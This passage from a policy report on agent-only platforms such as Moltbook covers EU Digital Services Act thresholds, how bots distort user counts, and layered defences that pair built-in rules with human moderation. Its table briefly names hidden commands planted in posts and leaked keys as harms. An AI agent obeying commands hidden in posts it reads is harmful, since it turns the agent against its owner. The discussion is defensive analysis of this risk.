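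The same chapter of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but it exempts small companies from this and most other duties specific to online platforms. Moltbook probably qualified as small when Schlicht launched it, and almost certainly doesn't under Meta. Even on a large platform, the right to complain only covers decisions about particular content or accounts. An owner who can't afford a posting fee probably couldn't complain under these provisions, so the law protects owners less against a badly chosen price than against a mistaken ban.

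The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), the European Commission placed ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in this category on 31 August 2026. The three services have four months to prepare for duties that include assessing the systemic risks they create, paying for annual independent audits and opening internal data to approved researchers. These duties would address many of the concerns about an operator's incentives, but they are unlikely to apply to an agent-only platform soon. Even if every registered agent counted as a user, Moltbook would have been far below the threshold in June.

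The Act's method of counting users fits such platforms badly. Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA* reports that services able to identify "inauthentic users, such as bots or scrapers", may leave them out of the count. On an agent-only platform, that could exclude nearly every account that posts. Counting every agent would be no better, because one owner could use a script to register hundreds of thousands. Counting owners and human readers fits the definition best, but a platform could then host a huge number of agents, and affect many people who never visit it, without reaching the threshold.

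### Combining rules with moderation

Much of the research on agent platforms favours some combination of the two approaches. Zerhoudi and colleagues want limits on prolific posters together with a program that selects posts for human review, and both DeepMind papers put human judgement behind automatic rules. Built-in rules would reduce the volume and raise the cost of abuse, and moderators would handle what remained. The main harms could be divided like this:

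| Harm | Built-in rules | Left to moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Limits and rising fees for each owner | Exemptions for useful bulk senders |
| False consensus | One vote per verified person | Groups of accounts that make the same claim in different words |
| Hidden commands | Small audiences for new accounts | Checking posts before more agents see them |
| Leaked secrets | Refusing text in the format of a key | Passwords and disguised keys |
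| Price-fixing | Easy entry for new sellers, and penalties based on market data | High prices that the measurements miss |
| Scams | Stakes, and caps on the money at risk | Deciding whether a seller was dishonest |

Reducing volume also makes moderation more accurate. Suppose a forum receives 30,000 posts a day, of which 420 are malicious. A program catches 90% of the malicious posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Reviewers then receive 1,857 posts, of which one in five is malicious. If limits and fees first remove 20,000 harmless but repetitive advertisements, reviewers receive 857 posts, of which 44% are malicious. At a minute per post, their work falls from 31 hours a day to 14. In both cases the program misses 42 malicious posts, so the operator still needs reports from agents and owners.

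*Distributional AGI Safety* calls this layering "defence in depth" and notes that it works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. On an agent-only platform, an attacker who can easily create new accounts can get around posting limits, bans and reputation systems, so these three layers may protect the forum little better than one.
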